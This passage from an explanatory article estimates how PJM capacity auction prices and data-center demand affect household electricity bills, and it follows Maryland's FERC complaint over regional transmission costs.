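PJM quotes capacity prices in dollars per megawatt per day. The American Public Power Association gives a price of $269.92 for the year from June 2025 and $329.17 for the year after. If a household draws 3 kilowatts, or 0.003 megawatts, when demand on the grid peaks, its share is 0.003 × $269.92 × 30 days, or $24.29 a month, in the first year and $29.63 a month in the second. The July 2025 auction added a little over $5 a month.

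| Year from June | Price per megawatt-day | Monthly cost at 3 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $269.92 | $24.29 |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $29.63 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $30.01 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $29.25 |

The last two prices come from PJM (2025) and Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*. Real bills will differ because utilities buy power in different ways and not every customer pays the auction price. The calculation also leaves out the reserve PJM buys on top of expected demand.

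The biggest jump came before these increases, in the auction for the year from June 2025, when capacity prices rose by more than 800 percent, according to the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *FERC and PJM Issues*. The previous price can't have been more than about $30 per megawatt-day, so the same household had been paying less than $3 a month for capacity.

Prices then stopped rising because they hit a cap. After Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained about the auctions, FERC approved a price cap and floor for the next two, S&P Global (2025) reported. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated that the cap saved customers $13.1 billion over the two auctions, according to Utility Dive. The July 2026 auction also cleared at a cap, and PJM still fell 6,831 megawatts short of what it needs for reliability (PJM, 2026).

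### How much of the increase comes from data centers?

The market monitor attributes $23.1 billion of capacity costs over three auctions, 49 percent of the total, to data centers, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* (2026). Adding the July 2026 auction raises that to $29.4 billion over four auctions, or 46 percent, according to Utility Dive. If data centers accounted for 49 percent of the example household's capacity charge, they would add about $14 a month to its bill on average over the first three years in the table. That is probably a little high, because data centers pay some of the capacity costs themselves.

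The monitor's estimate strongly supports Irfan's broader claim that data centers are raising bills in PJM. But it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from data centers that nobody will build, which is the effect in his headline. It compares the actual auctions with auctions without any data center demand, so it combines data centers that already use power with forecast ones.

Even a small amount of speculative load could matter, because PJM pays the same price for nearly all the capacity it buys in an area. A small loss of supply can matter for the same reason. Two old fossil fuel plants near Baltimore stayed out of the auction for 2025, and a study for Lapp's office estimated that their absence cost customers more than $5 billion, though they amounted to less than 1.5 percent of the capacity PJM bought. Data centers therefore weren't the only reason for the 800 percent jump.

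The evidence that data centers raise household bills is much weaker outside PJM. The consultancy E3, in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), concluded that growth in demand is only one of many things pushing up rates. It cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study with similar results, except in the PJM region, and a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in rates in some counties after their first data center arrived. Analysts told Fortune (2026) in March that data centers were a growing part of the problem but getting an outsized share of the blame.

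In *Data centers & electricity*, Masley goes further and argues that data centers had not raised national prices as of 2025. His best example is Virginia, where data centers use a larger share of the electricity than in any other state. Yet residential rates there rose 28.1 percent between 2020 and 2025, slightly less than the national increase Irfan reported.

Both findings can be true because only about a fifth of Americans live in PJM's territory. If data centers raised bills there by 10 percent and had no effect anywhere else, the national average would rise by about 2 percent. That would be hard to detect in a year like 2025, when retail prices rose 7 percent for many reasons, as Bove (2026) reported in *2025 was a turning point for your electricity bill*.

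New demand can also push prices in either direction. A utility with spare plants and lines can spread their fixed cost over more sales, which lowers the rate for everyone. PJM has no such spare capacity, so more demand means paying more for scarce capacity and building new lines. PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025, so Masley's Virginia figures, which compare 2020 with 2025, include only about half a year of them and provide little evidence about what happened afterward.

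Irfan's October 1 list of causes therefore better explains bills nationwide, while his October 21 story is more useful for understanding PJM. In the introduction to the newsletter interview, his colleague wrote that power was getting more expensive everywhere and called data centers a major culprit, without separating the national and regional pictures. That claim was well supported in Maryland and New Jersey but not in most of the country.

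### Maryland's complaint

Lapp's letter was mainly about how much new demand PJM should plan for. On May 7, 2026, his office filed a complaint with FERC about who pays for the power lines. PJM had approved $22 billion of regional transmission projects in three rounds of planning, and the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026) argued that data centers outside the state were the main reason for them. PJM divides part of the cost among zones by their share of peak demand, and the rest by a model of which zones use each new line. Under this formula, Maryland's share of the capital cost is $2 billion. Customers will pay that back over decades, plus utility profits, which will add $1.6 billion to their bills in the first ten years.

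Households would pay $823 million of that, or about $345 for the average customer, according to a letter from the state's members of Congress that 97.7 The Bay published in *Maryland Democrats Urge FERC to Protect Marylanders from Rising Electricity Costs*. That is less than $3 a month, which is much less than the capacity charges but would be added to them. Projects built between 2031 and 2035 could add another $5.4 billion in capital costs, according to projections in a study for Lapp's office.

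PJM asked FERC in July to dismiss the complaint against it. Its *Motion to Dismiss, Conditional Motion to Intervene, and Answer* (2026) argued that only the companies that own the lines can propose changes to the formula. An earlier method charged whoever caused the need for a line. FERC had replaced it with one that charges whoever benefits, and PJM thought going back could defeat Lapp's own purpose. PJM also objected to re-studying finished plans, because its planners consider the system as a whole and don't attribute individual lines to particular kinds of customer. That is a practical difficulty for Maryland, but it also means PJM's planning never establishes how much of a new line is due to data centers.

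PJM added that states decide how to divide costs among their own retail customers. Maryland can do that for data centers in Maryland, but it can't charge those in Virginia. Lapp's office made this point in *OPC asks federal regulators to expand and clarify 'show cause' order*, after FERC issued orders on large customers to PJM and five other grid operators in June. According to the law firm White & Case, the orders cover customers with a peak demand above 50 megawatts and require the operators to justify or change how they connect and charge those customers. In *FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs*, Lapp told Inside Climate News that FERC shared his aim of protecting ordinary customers. But its order didn't directly address the regional projects in his complaint.

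The complaint was still pending late that summer, and no ruling on it has been reported since. A related PJM proposal would have let the grid operator cut supply to some large new customers during shortages if they hadn't brought matching generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*.

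The Energy Department also addressed speculative load in a filing, saying that tracking delayed, reduced and canceled projects could help charge the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). In November, PJM proposed studying requests from large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

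PJM still has to cover its 6,831-megawatt shortfall. In July it asked FERC for permission to buy the missing capacity on 15-year contracts. Lapp's office estimated that this could cost Maryland customers up to $562 million. Jon Gordon of Advanced Energy United, a renewable energy trade group, told Inside Climate News that PJM has to prepare in case the data centers are built, but that existing customers could pay for capacity bought for projects that developers later cancel.
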